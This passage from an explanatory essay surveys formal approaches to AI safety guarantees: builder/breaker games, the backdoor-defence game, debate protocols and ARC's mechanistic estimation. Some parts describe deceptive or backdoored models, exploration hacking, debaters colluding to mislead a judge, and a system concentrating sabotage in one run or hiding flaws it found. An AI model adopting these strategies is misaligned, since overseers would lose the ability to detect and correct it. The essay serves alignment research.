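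The search can still cover many dangers whose details are beyond human understanding. Nobody could write down the transistor attack in the SmartVault example, because it uses physics that people don't know. But the breaker only has to argue that an AI could discover such physics and that the reporter would then conceal the attack.

Christiano compares the method to the early days of modern cryptography. Cryptographers could start with stories about how someone might learn part of a secret message, and over time they turned this informal idea into precise definitions such as semantic security. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if an eavesdropper with realistic computing power learns essentially nothing from the encrypted message except perhaps its length. With such definitions, cryptographers no longer had to imagine every trick an eavesdropper might use, because they could prove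 that any successful trick would also solve a mathematical problem they believed to be hard.

The comparison with cryptography shows that informal stories can lead to real guarantees, but not that they will in alignment. A cryptographer can specify a message, a key and an eavesdropper's computing power exactly. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can make a story about the world fully precise, because too much is happening. He also acknowledges that alignment researchers still lack a precise definition of the failure they want to exclude. He thinks the parts of a story that matter can often be made precise, at least in toy examples. Alignment is where cryptography was before it had its definitions, so surviving the game doesn't give a method anything like a cryptographic proof.

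### Who decides what is plausible

Another researcher tested the standard with a story that fits almost any method. The developers overlook some circumstance, and the AI learns a rule that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in that one. When it occurs, the AI does something terrible. Nothing in this story contradicts what people know about the world, so on a literal reading every method fails and the standard is empty.

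Christiano agreed that he often starts from a story like this, but said he then has to fill in what rule the AI learned, why training favoured it, and why it leads to disaster in this circumstance. Sometimes these details conflict. For example, another rule might do better on the training data, in which case training would probably not have produced the harmful one. He can't specify every parameter of a network, so he adds a limited amount of detail and then decides whether the story is plausible enough. He conceded that this takes discretion, and the other researcher doubted they could reproduce his judgements.

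ELK makes the judgement easier by also requiring the breaker to show that the AI understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer, and knew it was wrong. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a good example, but someone replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether it is still the same diamond.

Christiano and colleagues also set aside a reporter that answers honestly until 2022 and then says "banana" to every question. They expect realistic regularisation (techniques that discourage needlessly complicated solutions) to prevent it. This is reasonable, but it is an assumption about inductive bias, since the banana reporter fits the training data as well as the direct translator does. They still allow the human simulator as a counterexample because they have no similar reason to think that training would avoid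 it.

So the method still needs a prior. Instead of numerical probabilities, it uses a rough division between stories about failures that training might realistically produce and stories about failures that it wouldn't. This is an advantage when nobody can defend precise probabilities. But careful researchers may draw the line in different places, so a guarantee isn't fully stated until they specify where they drew it.

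### Demski's version with probabilities

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski suggests playing the game with probabilities. The builder argues for safety from a few clearly stated assumptions, each as plausible as possible. The breaker either finds a gap in the argument or uses a counterexample to show that an assumption isn't plausible enough. If the builder thinks a counterexample is too unlikely to matter, the builder has to state that as an assumption.

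Demski illustrates this with coins. The builder claims that at least one coin will land heads, and the breaker replies that they might all land tails. With ten fair coins, the probability of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if all tails would mean catastrophe. With billions of coins, it is practically zero. But this figure, like the one for the chatbot's 10,000 misjudgements, is right only if the events are independent. In Demski's game, the breaker could point out that a forger might have made all the coins with tails on both sides, and the builder would then have to state and defend the assumption that they are genuine.

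An unlikely counterexample can also be a sign of many others. If someone finds fifty independent ways for a system to fail, each with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one happens is about 39%. Demski therefore wants the breaker to consider the whole family of failures that a story belongs to.

Redundant arguments can reduce the dependence on any single assumption. Demski imagines three assumptions and three arguments for safety, each using a different pair of assumptions. If one assumption is false, one argument still holds. Suppose each assumption has an independent 90% chance of being true. A single argument that needs two of them has an 81% chance of holding, but there is a 97.2% chance that at least one of the three arguments holds. Demski warns that such figures are easy to inflate by counting weak arguments.

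This version gives a more familiar conditional guarantee, with stated assumptions and a tolerated probability of failure. But it loses one advantage of Christiano's original, where the breaker can reject a method without estimating how likely it is to fail. The builder now has to assign probabilities to claims about how a highly capable AI will generalise, and those probabilities are hard to defend.

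Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in a discussion with Demski that the game leads people to treat one speculative danger after another as real, until they are exploring only a small and contorted set of solutions. For example, suppose developers reward an AI for approaching diamonds. It might come to value diamonds, or it might come to value the reward signal and try to tamper with it. After hearing a breaker's story about tampering, people may abandon this simple kind of training instead of studying which conditions lead to which outcome.

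Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument or to run the experiment, and Turner accepted that his complaint was about how people usually play the game. The complaint is still stronger against the worst-case version, where evidence that a failure is unlikely doesn't help the builder. Even in the probabilistic version, Demski doubts that experiments on current systems can show much about highly capable ones. He compares this to judging the land beyond a hill by exploring only the near side.

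## Guarantees against an adversary with limited powers

The breaker in Christiano's game sometimes represents an AI system that is trying to defeat its overseers, and sometimes a training process that might produce such a system by accident. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris warns against confusing the two. A misaligned AI may search for whatever its overseers have missed. If they block 99 of the 100 ways it could get past them, they have gained very little, because it can use the hundredth. Gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't search for ways to cause harm. If half the models it might find are aligned, developers have about an even chance of getting an aligned one. The risk from training therefore depends on how common bad models are, not on whether one exists.

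Developers can infer little about the danger of a training method from the possibility of a human simulator, like the one in the SmartVault example, until someone estimates how often training would produce one. But once they have trained and deployed a deceptive system, it looks for their mistakes, so they can't be reassured by having made only a few.

A worst-case guarantee makes sense against an adversary with limited powers. It can't cover one with unlimited powers, so whoever offers the guarantee has to specify what the adversary can and can't do.

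### How cryptographers limit an opponent

No encryption scheme protects a message from someone who already has the key. Before cryptographers prove that a scheme is secure, they therefore specify what the opponent knows, what it can compute and what it can touch. A typical eavesdropper knows the encryption method, sees every encrypted message and has a realistic amount of computing time, but doesn't have the key or access to the sender's laptop. The proof then covers every opponent within those limits. Cryptographers choose a simple, pessimistic opponent because a scheme that defeats it also works in easier situations. As Shlegeris points out, they don't believe someone is always listening.

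Most such proofs rest on a hardness assumption, the claim that no algorithm can solve a certain mathematical problem in a realistic time. A well-known example of such a problem is factoring the product of two huge primes. Any successful attack on the scheme would yield a fast algorithm for the hard problem, so no attack can succeed if the assumption is true.

Anyone can test a hardness assumption without access to the system that depends on it. Mathematicians can try to factor large numbers without using a bank's computers, and years of failed attempts by many people are evidence that factoring is hard. The assumption that a particular AI system isn't deceptive is much harder to test, because testers have to rely on the behaviour of the system they suspect.

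In a recent example of such testing, Anthropic released four papers at the end of November 2026 with results found by an internal version of its Claude model. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Such an attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and the other three papers support the security of this type of encryption. Users therefore learned something about their margin of safety before anyone had attacked a real system.

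### The backdoor game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to hidden behaviour in a model. It defines a game between an attacker and a defender, who both know a class F of functions that map every input to 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution, called the trigger.
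3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to tell which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and only has to judge the input it is given. This is easier than searching a model for a trigger in advance, which earlier work showed can be computationally infeasible.

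A small ε helps the defender in this game, even though a rarer trigger is harder to catch in ordinary testing. If f* almost always agrees with f, the defender can run f* on random inputs, learn from the answers what a normal function in F would do, and predict the answer to the suspicious input. If the prediction differs from f*'s actual answer, the input is probably the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

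Whether it works depends on how varied F is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. The class of all 256 labellings of the eight kinds of oatmeal has a VC dimension of 8. The threshold systems in Agarwal's example have a VC dimension of only 1, because no threshold can give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

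For a class with VC dimension d and a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible defence has

*probability of error = min( 1/2, a constant × d × ε )*

up to constant factors, when d is large. Their proof also gives rough numbers. The defender takes samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, small enough that most samples contain no input on which f and f* differ. With enough votes, the probability of error is then at most about 15dε. For a class with d = 100, this gives:

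| Share of inputs the backdoor may change | Sample size | Limit on the defender's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 50% (no better than a coin flip) |

The attacker's side of the proof uses the pairing argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose the inputs are d cases that F can label in every possible way, and the attacker picks a labelling at random and then reverses the answer to the trigger. The new labelling is just as random as the old one, so the defender cannot tell whether the answer was reversed. If F contained every function, the defender could never detect a single changed answer, so the guarantee is meaningful only because F is smaller.

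This condition is hard for modern AI to meet. A large neural network's VC dimension is usually at least on the order of its number of weights. With a billion weights, the proof would give 99% confidence only if the backdoor affected less than one input in a trillion.

### Defenders with limited time

The learning method in that proof takes exponential time, so no real defender could use it on a large problem. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They prove that when ε is small enough, an efficient defender can protect any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also construct an artificial class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, so the reverse isn't true in general.

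Decision trees are a more natural example of a fast defence. A decision tree runs a series of yes-or-no tests on an input and returns the answer stored at the leaf the input reaches. If the inputs are random strings of bits, one input in 2³⁰ reaches a given leaf 30 tests deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a million needs 30 or more tests.

Suppose a backdoor may change the answer on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and a leaf at depth b in the backdoored tree. The trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least one input in 2^(a+b), so a + b must be at least 60. Because the trigger is chosen at random, a is almost certainly below 30, and b must then be above 30. The defender therefore only has to run the tree once and reject any input that reaches a leaf deeper than 30.

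Christiano and colleagues call this defence "mechanistic" because it analyses how the tree computes its answer. It doesn't learn anything from examples.

Program obfuscation blocks any similar defence for programs in general. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves exactly as before, but nobody can work out in a realistic time which of several equivalent programs it came from. Cryptographers have shown how to build one from well-studied hardness assumptions. If those assumptions hold, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin flip against every backdoor in the class of polynomial-size circuits, which covers essentially every program that runs in a realistic time. This holds even if the backdoor changes only one answer out of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the input in bits. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win in that case, because the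 VC dimension of such a class grows only polynomially while ε shrinks exponentially.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but trained networks are already hard to interpret, so a weaker form of the same problem may well arise. A defender who had also observed the model's training might overcome this problem, but the guarantee would then need assumptions about the training process too.

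### Is deceptive alignment like a backdoor?

The game is an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. The original function f represents a fully cooperative model, f* represents the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input from which f* can tell that it is no longer in training. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* warns that the relevance of the results depends on how strong this analogy is.

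The weak point is the assumption that the trigger is random. The defence needs this assumption because an attacker who could choose the trigger before choosing f could make the honest and backdoored cases look identical. But a deceptive model's cue isn't chosen at random. It depends on the network's architecture and training data, and it could be the kind of input on which a defender's predictions are least reliable. By Shlegeris's distinction, the game is also too pessimistic in one respect, because its attacker designs f* to escape detection and gradient descent doesn't.

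Christiano and colleagues are also dissatisfied with defences that rely on learning. If training produced a deceptive model, training another model on its answers might make that model deceptive too. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which could look for the part of the model that detects training. But they have few examples so far, and a decision tree is much easier to read than a neural network.

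### Using one AI system to check another

Debate restricts the opponent in a different way. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system.

In the original theory, both debaters had unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge then needs to read very little. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit with a million logic gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, names a gate whose output is wrong, which takes about 20 bits. The judge can settle the dispute by reading about 23 bits, which are Bob's 20 plus one each for the gate's output and its two inputs.

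Real AI systems have limited computing power, so a theory that gives the honest debater unlimited power may hide an advantage for liars. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this problem for some questions. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only slightly more time than it takes to work out the answer, and still wins against a dishonest debater with unlimited time. When each step has a fixed answer, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the number of steps.

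One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice carries out the review and justifies each step. If she leaves out a study because its methods are flawed, Bob can challenge that step. Alice then has to predict what share of human raters would agree about the flaw, say three quarters. The raters judge only that question, and Alice wins if her prediction is close enough. When judgements vary between people like this, the number of judgements needed grows with the square of how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in them.

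The protocol has two demanding requirements. Alice has to write out an argument that people could check in full given enough time, and both debaters have to predict human judgements very accurately. An AI system might know something, perhaps from patterns in a huge amount of data, without being able to write such an argument for it.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters could avoid writing everything out by splitting a question into parts and debating only one part. But this gives a dishonest debater a new way to win. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the claim is false. Alice then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which, and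 nobody knows a fast way to do that. Human debaters in earlier experiments ran into this problem without anyone planning it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Bob now gives a probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 90% probability of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so Alice gains very little from obfuscation.

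The main theorem limits Bob's computing power relative to Alice's. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps Alice's average payoff to at most

*(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η*

where d is the number of rounds of splitting, η is a small error and ρ measures how delicate the argument is. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose arguments are stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, as long as η is small enough.

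An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. Overturning the majority would require a quarter of those studies to be wrong. In the worst case, a 25% chance of error in each study could therefore overturn the conclusion for certain, which makes ρ equal to 4. If all the studies agreed, ρ would be 2. A mathematical proof with many steps is much less stable, since one wrong step invalidates it.

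Bob can still reject unstable arguments that are false, but he will also reject ones that are true. Stability therefore affects the protocol's usefulness more than its safety.

The constants in Bob's effort can be very large, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as comparable to Alice's. His effort grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. His effort also grows with 1/η², and η has to be smaller than the reward for honesty. With ten rounds and ρ = 2, that reward is 1/2,048, so 1/η² is at least 4 million. With ρ = 4, 1/η² is at least 18 trillion. The guarantee is practical only for fairly shallow debates about very stable arguments.

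The theorem proves that a good strategy for Bob exists, but doesn't show that training will find it. The construction in the proof requires the true answers. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. An early version of the theorem contained a mistake because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three other researchers found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. Stating assumptions precisely lets other people discover when those assumptions don't support the conclusion.

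### Can one prover be enough?

In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi question debate's basic assumptions that the debaters have equal abilities and that at least one is truthful. They instead study protocols in which a single AI system has to convince a sceptical verifier.

No such protocol can be efficient for every task that depends on outside answers, such as human judgements. If a result depends on a million answers all being right, the verifier has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that the result stays the same if a small share of the answers are wrong. If it can tolerate errors in 1% of them, the verifier needs on the order of 100 spot checks, however many answers there are. This version is secure against cheaters who run in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against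 cheaters with unlimited computing power, but the verifier has to do more work.

They argue that robustness is natural because people make mistakes anyway, and that developers could get it by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This works if the mistakes are independent. If everyone has the same blind spot, the majority will be wrong too, and the share of wrong answers may be much larger than 1%.

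*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) assumes instead that whoever supplies the outside answers signs them digitally, so that an AI system can't invent or alter them. A verifier can then check the whole computation quickly without trusting a second AI, but it has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret. Debate, robust computation and signed answers all avoid the same impossibility result, and a developer can choose whichever assumption is easiest to defend for a given task.

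### What the UK debate safety case assumes

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to connect these theorems to a real deployment. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for thinking that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Their sketch, written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI system slightly better than people at AI research. It works for its developer in an isolated datacentre, and the main worry is that it will sabotage the research. The argument requires the following assumptions:

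- During training, the debaters try the strategies that would earn high rewards. They don't avoid some of them to stop training from reinforcing them, which is known as exploration hacking.
- Training ends close to the best possible play for both debaters.
- A debater can't win with an obfuscated argument.
- Most of the questions that matter have stable arguments.
- A complete debate, with every branch explored, would reach the right answer to most questions.
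- Human judges make no large systematic errors, and neither does the model that imitates them in training.
- Training continues while the system is in use, often enough to keep its error rate from rising.
- Serious harm would take many bad actions, and the system can't make that many in a single run or coordinate across runs.

Prover-estimator debate helps with the third assumption, but the others depend mostly on facts about training, people and the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking, which they call a major gap. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest requirements. They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

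The last assumption shows why an average error rate isn't enough against an adversary. Suppose sabotage takes at least ten bad actions in a run of 100, and 1% of the system's actions are bad on average. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is below one in ten million. But the average is also 1% if every action is bad in one run out of a hundred and none are bad in the others. A system looking for an opportunity to sabotage the research would concentrate its bad actions in the same run. Buhl and colleagues want to reset the datacentre after each run and put the finished research through repeated debates. This may catch such a run, but only if the judges can recognise what went wrong.

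### If the opponent outgrows the limit

A limit on an adversary's abilities that holds for today's AI systems may not hold for their successors. Cryptographers can prepare for stronger adversaries by lengthening a key, which makes an attack take millions of times more work while honest users hardly notice. Longer keys protect against faster computers, but not against a better algorithm.

AI systems have begun to find better algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes mathematical flaws that a Claude model found in a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and an improved attack on a weakened form of a widely used cipher. Neither result affects systems in use. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had found further weaknesses. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered,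 2026) reports that both companies plan to replace the encryption in their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

People could respond in time here because the weaknesses became known and replacements were ready. A misaligned AI that discovered it could break its overseers' assumptions would have a reason to hide this. The overseers may also have no better method to switch to.

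Debate is less exposed to this problem in one respect, because its theorems compare the debaters with each other. If Alice becomes ten times more capable, Bob may too, especially if both are copies of one model. But the human judge doesn't improve with them. Buhl and colleagues limit their sketch to a system that isn't extremely superhuman, partly because a more capable one might manipulate its own training. Copies of one model may also put a shared goal ahead of winning. The theorems assume that each debater tries to get the highest score, so they don't cover debaters that cooperate to mislead the judge instead.

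### If the game leaves something out

A proof about a game covers only the moves that the game allows. Before Claude found mathematical flaws in ciphers, Anthropic used it to find errors in several major encryption libraries. Those errors came from how programmers wrote the code, so a proof about the algorithm would not have prevented them.

Designers can also make mistakes when they build a scheme on a hard problem. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to examine published cryptographic designs and found eight that fail to deliver what their designers promised. Each failed "one level above its supporting assumption". Some designs represented their data in a way that exposed a relation they were supposed to hide. In others, the designers had calculated security for one distribution of random values, but the scheme produced another. Specialists made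 these mistakes in a field with exact definitions. Such mistakes may be harder to avoid in an alignment proof, which also has to describe people and organisations.

The debate theorems model the human judge as a function that takes a question and returns an answer, perhaps with some random variation. They therefore don't cover a debater that flatters, frightens or tires out the judge. Buhl and colleagues treat manipulation as a separate threat and propose a separate argument for the copy of the system that talks to researchers. They also list as threats malicious code hidden in the datacentre's output and the system's escape from the datacentre, neither of which the debate game represents.

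An honest judge who never errs on a single question may still miss a trick that spans several. Alice could change what she means by "safe" from one subclaim to the next, so that each subclaim might be true but together they wouldn't support the conclusion. In prover-estimator debate, the judge sees only the last subclaim and may never notice the change. In the 2023 protocols, a debater can expose the inconsistency by asking a separate copy of its opponent what the word means. Buhl and colleagues hope a future protocol will combine this kind of cross-examination with protection against obfuscated arguments.

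## Guarantees over a class of training processes

The attacker in the backdoor game may hand over any program, even an obfuscated one that no efficient defender can analyse. Developers checking their own AI system are in a better position, because its weights come from a training run they control and can watch step by step. ARC therefore proposes a guarantee that covers any network a training process can produce, with an analysis that runs alongside training.

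This scope is still wide enough to include every training algorithm, so nobody has to show that training favours honest systems. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thinks the method would probably work even if training always makes highly capable systems pursue whatever it rewards. He argues that other approaches depend on finding some adjustment to training that prevents this. The guarantee would let developers estimate accurately how often a network does something catastrophic, but it would not make the network safe. They would still have to train the network until the estimate was low enough.

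### Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

ARC's plan starts with a detector, a program that reads an AI system's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Developers might build one from several AI models that investigate each output at length, though this would be too slow for everyday use. During training, the developers would search for kinds of input that make a catastrophe more likely and train the system to behave well on them. Both steps require the probability of a catastrophe for a given distribution of inputs.

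The usual way to estimate this probability is to run the system on random inputs and count the catastrophes. If one input in a billion causes a catastrophe, there is a 99.9% chance that a million samples will contain none.

ARC gives an example of how knowledge of a system's structure can help. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the system shows they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see one catastrophe, but only about a million to see each condition once, or 3 million altogether.

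Three million samples give only a rough estimate, because each condition appears about once in a million samples. With 100 million samples per condition, the typical error is about 10% for each probability and 17% for their product. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ samples to be that accurate.

As with Demski's coins, the estimate is right only if the conditions are independent. If a single hidden trigger caused all three, a catastrophe could be a trillion times more likely than estimated.

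### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that knowledge of structure is always at least as good as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. In its "train and explain" form, each network architecture has an estimator G that works with any training algorithm. For every training algorithm T, there is also an explaining algorithm E, which takes at most a constant multiple of T's time. E follows the training run and writes an explanation of the network's structure. Using this explanation, G estimates the network's average output with an error that satisfies

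*avg [ G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − μ ]² ≤ ε² × avg [ σ² ]*

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the random seed, which fixes every random choice in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.
- T(s) is the set of weights that training produces from this seed, and E(s) is the explanation that E produces from the same seed.
- c is the context, a randomly chosen situation or question. The rest of the network's input, x, is also random.
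- μ is the network's true average output in context c over all values of x, and σ² is the variance of its output.
- ε is the tolerance. G may take about as long as it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, so a smaller ε allows more time but demands more accuracy.
- "avg" means the average over random seeds and contexts.

The right-hand side is the error of random sampling. An average of N samples has an expected squared error of σ²/N, and N is 1/ε² here. If 1% of inputs cause a catastrophe, σ² is 0.0099, and 10,000 samples give a typical error of about 0.1 percentage points. G has to do at least as well in about the same time.

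This is a low standard for rare catastrophes. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that N samples give a worse estimate than guessing zero once the true probability is below 1/N. If the probability is one in a billion in every context, an estimator that always answers "zero" meets the bound for any budget up to nearly a billion runs. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The safety plan depends on this further assumption.

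Averaging over seeds also weakens the guarantee for any single training run, because G may make a larger error on a few runs if it does well enough on the rest.

### From random weights to trained weights

The principle has three main versions, which differ in the networks they cover and in where the explanation comes from.

| Version | Networks covered | Source of the explanation | Error averaged over |
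| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | Typical untrained networks | None needed | Weights |
| Any weights, ideal advice | Every setting of the weights | An adviser with unlimited computing power | Contexts |
| Trained weights | Whatever T produces | E, working alongside T | Seeds and contexts |

All three versions fit the "train and explain" form. If T returns random weights, there is no learned structure for E to explain. If T and E both have unlimited computing power, T can choose the worst possible weights and E can write the best possible explanation, which gives the version with ideal advice. That version guarantees only that a good explanation exists, which doesn't help a developer who can't find it. The version for trained weights also limits E's running time, so a developer could feasibly run it. If E takes as long as T, running both takes twice as long as training alone, which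 ARC considers a minor drawback if it avoids a catastrophe.

E has to observe the training because the finished weights may not show how they were produced. For example, T might try many random networks and keep one whose average output happens to be unusually high. No structure in the weights explains the high average, but E observed the search and can record that the network is an outlier. G then has to rely on that record without verifying it. ARC estimates that an estimator that verified the record would have its running time multiplied by the number of weights, or by a billion for a network with a billion weights.

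The order of "for every" and "there exists" matters here too, because it lets the explaining algorithm E depend on the training method T. The principle therefore doesn't guarantee that one explaining algorithm works for all training methods. Developers who changed their training method might need a new explaining algorithm, and the principle doesn't specify how to design it.

### Why the estimator has to answer random questions

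ARC added the random context c to fix a flaw in its first formulation, where the explanation could contain the one number that G had to estimate.

With contexts, the explanation can't list every answer. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, each with its own average. The explanation is not allowed to be much longer than the network's weights, and even a list of a trillion answers would cover less than one context in a quintillion. Because the context is random, G can do well only if the explanation helps it work out answers that aren't listed.

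ARC can't require G to be accurate in every context. A network might treat c as a computer program and run it, and an explanation written before c is known can't describe the structure of every possible program. So the bound allows large errors in rare contexts. But a deceptive system might misbehave only in a very specific situation, such as when it has evidence that its overseers can't see it. If one context in a trillion contains that evidence, G could be wrong about that context with almost no effect on the average error.

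In a more recent description, Christiano allows extra advice for specific questions. If a question takes n bits to specify, the estimator may need about n more bits of explanation to answer it. This would let developers ask about a particular dangerous situation if they know how to describe it.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The principle as stated is trivially true, because random sampling always matches itself. ARC rules this out by requiring G to be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure and never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The principle's content therefore depends on a term that ARC can so far explain only by example. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, acknowledged in June 2026 that the term has no clear definition.

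One of Winer's examples is estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimator might start by assuming that even and odd are equally likely and that different numbers are unrelated. It then corrects only the 1,000 checked cases, which moves its estimate from 50% to 50.000002%.

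A mechanistic estimator can still choose at random which cases to check, but it is not allowed to extrapolate from them. It can therefore be badly wrong if there is a pattern it doesn't know about. If a network outputs 1 on every input, but a crude analysis suggests an average of 0, checking a hundred inputs hardly changes the estimate. To get the average right, the estimator needs an explanation of why the output is always 1.

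ARC believes that such an explanation always exists, because a surprising regularity in a computation must have a reason. For example, suppose a circuit checks whether x₁ and x₂ are both true and whether x₂ and x₃ are both true, and outputs 1 only when both checks succeed. Each check succeeds a quarter of the time on random inputs, so treating them as independent gives an average output of 1/16. The true average is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 only when all three inputs are true. The explanation is that both checks use x₂. Given this explanation, G gets the right answer without running the circuit.

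Some of a network's behaviour may be due to chance. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 about 49% of the time, and only the first ten bits affect the result. The explanation can identify those ten bits, and G can then try all 1,024 combinations of their values. If G has time to try only some, it treats the rest as equally likely to give 0 or 1. ARC argues that this still does at least as well as sampling.

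### Results for random problems

ARC first solved a geometry problem that involves no learned weights. A flat boundary through the centre of a sphere divides its surface in half. Given k such boundaries in random directions, and a chosen side of each, the problem is to estimate the share of the surface that lies on every chosen side. If the boundaries were all at right angles, the share would be exactly 1/2^k, but random boundaries are tilted slightly towards or away from each other.

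ARC's algorithm adds the boundaries one at a time. After each one, it replaces the description of the remaining region with the best low-degree polynomial approximation, whose average it can calculate exactly. More computing time allows a higher degree. In 100 dimensions, the time needed for a million samples is enough for degree 3. ARC reported in 2025 that the algorithm is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* presents a more general form of the method, which also covers the share of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula.

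Wu and colleagues then turned to neural networks with random weights. Their method uses cumulants, which are statistics that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far a distribution departs from a normal distribution. The inputs are normally distributed, so their cumulants are known. Without running the network on any input, the method calculates approximate cumulants for the first layer, uses those to approximate the second layer's, and continues to the output.

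For a fixed number of layers and sufficiently high accuracy, the method is provably faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width (the number of neurons in each layer). The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, and the guarantee holds on average over random weights.

The experiments used a more common type of network with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four they were about 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that it would do better than sampling again in a wider network. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised it for real hardware.

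The method did particularly well on rare events. With as much compute as it takes to run 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error under 30%. That many samples would have only about a 1% chance of including even one such event. This is the best evidence so far that a mechanistic estimator could detect dangers that testing would miss.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees apply only to random weights and training makes the weights less random.

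The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares these results to the base case of a proof by induction. All networks start with random weights, so an estimator that works at the start might stay accurate if someone could update it after every training step. That update would be the inductive step, and ARC expects it to be much harder. Until someone finds it, the guarantee covers only untrained networks, which pose no danger because they have learned nothing.

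### Trained networks and recent results

ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, and training sets only the weights from it to the output. The cumulant method fails here because it leaves out the high-order cumulants, which training can make large.

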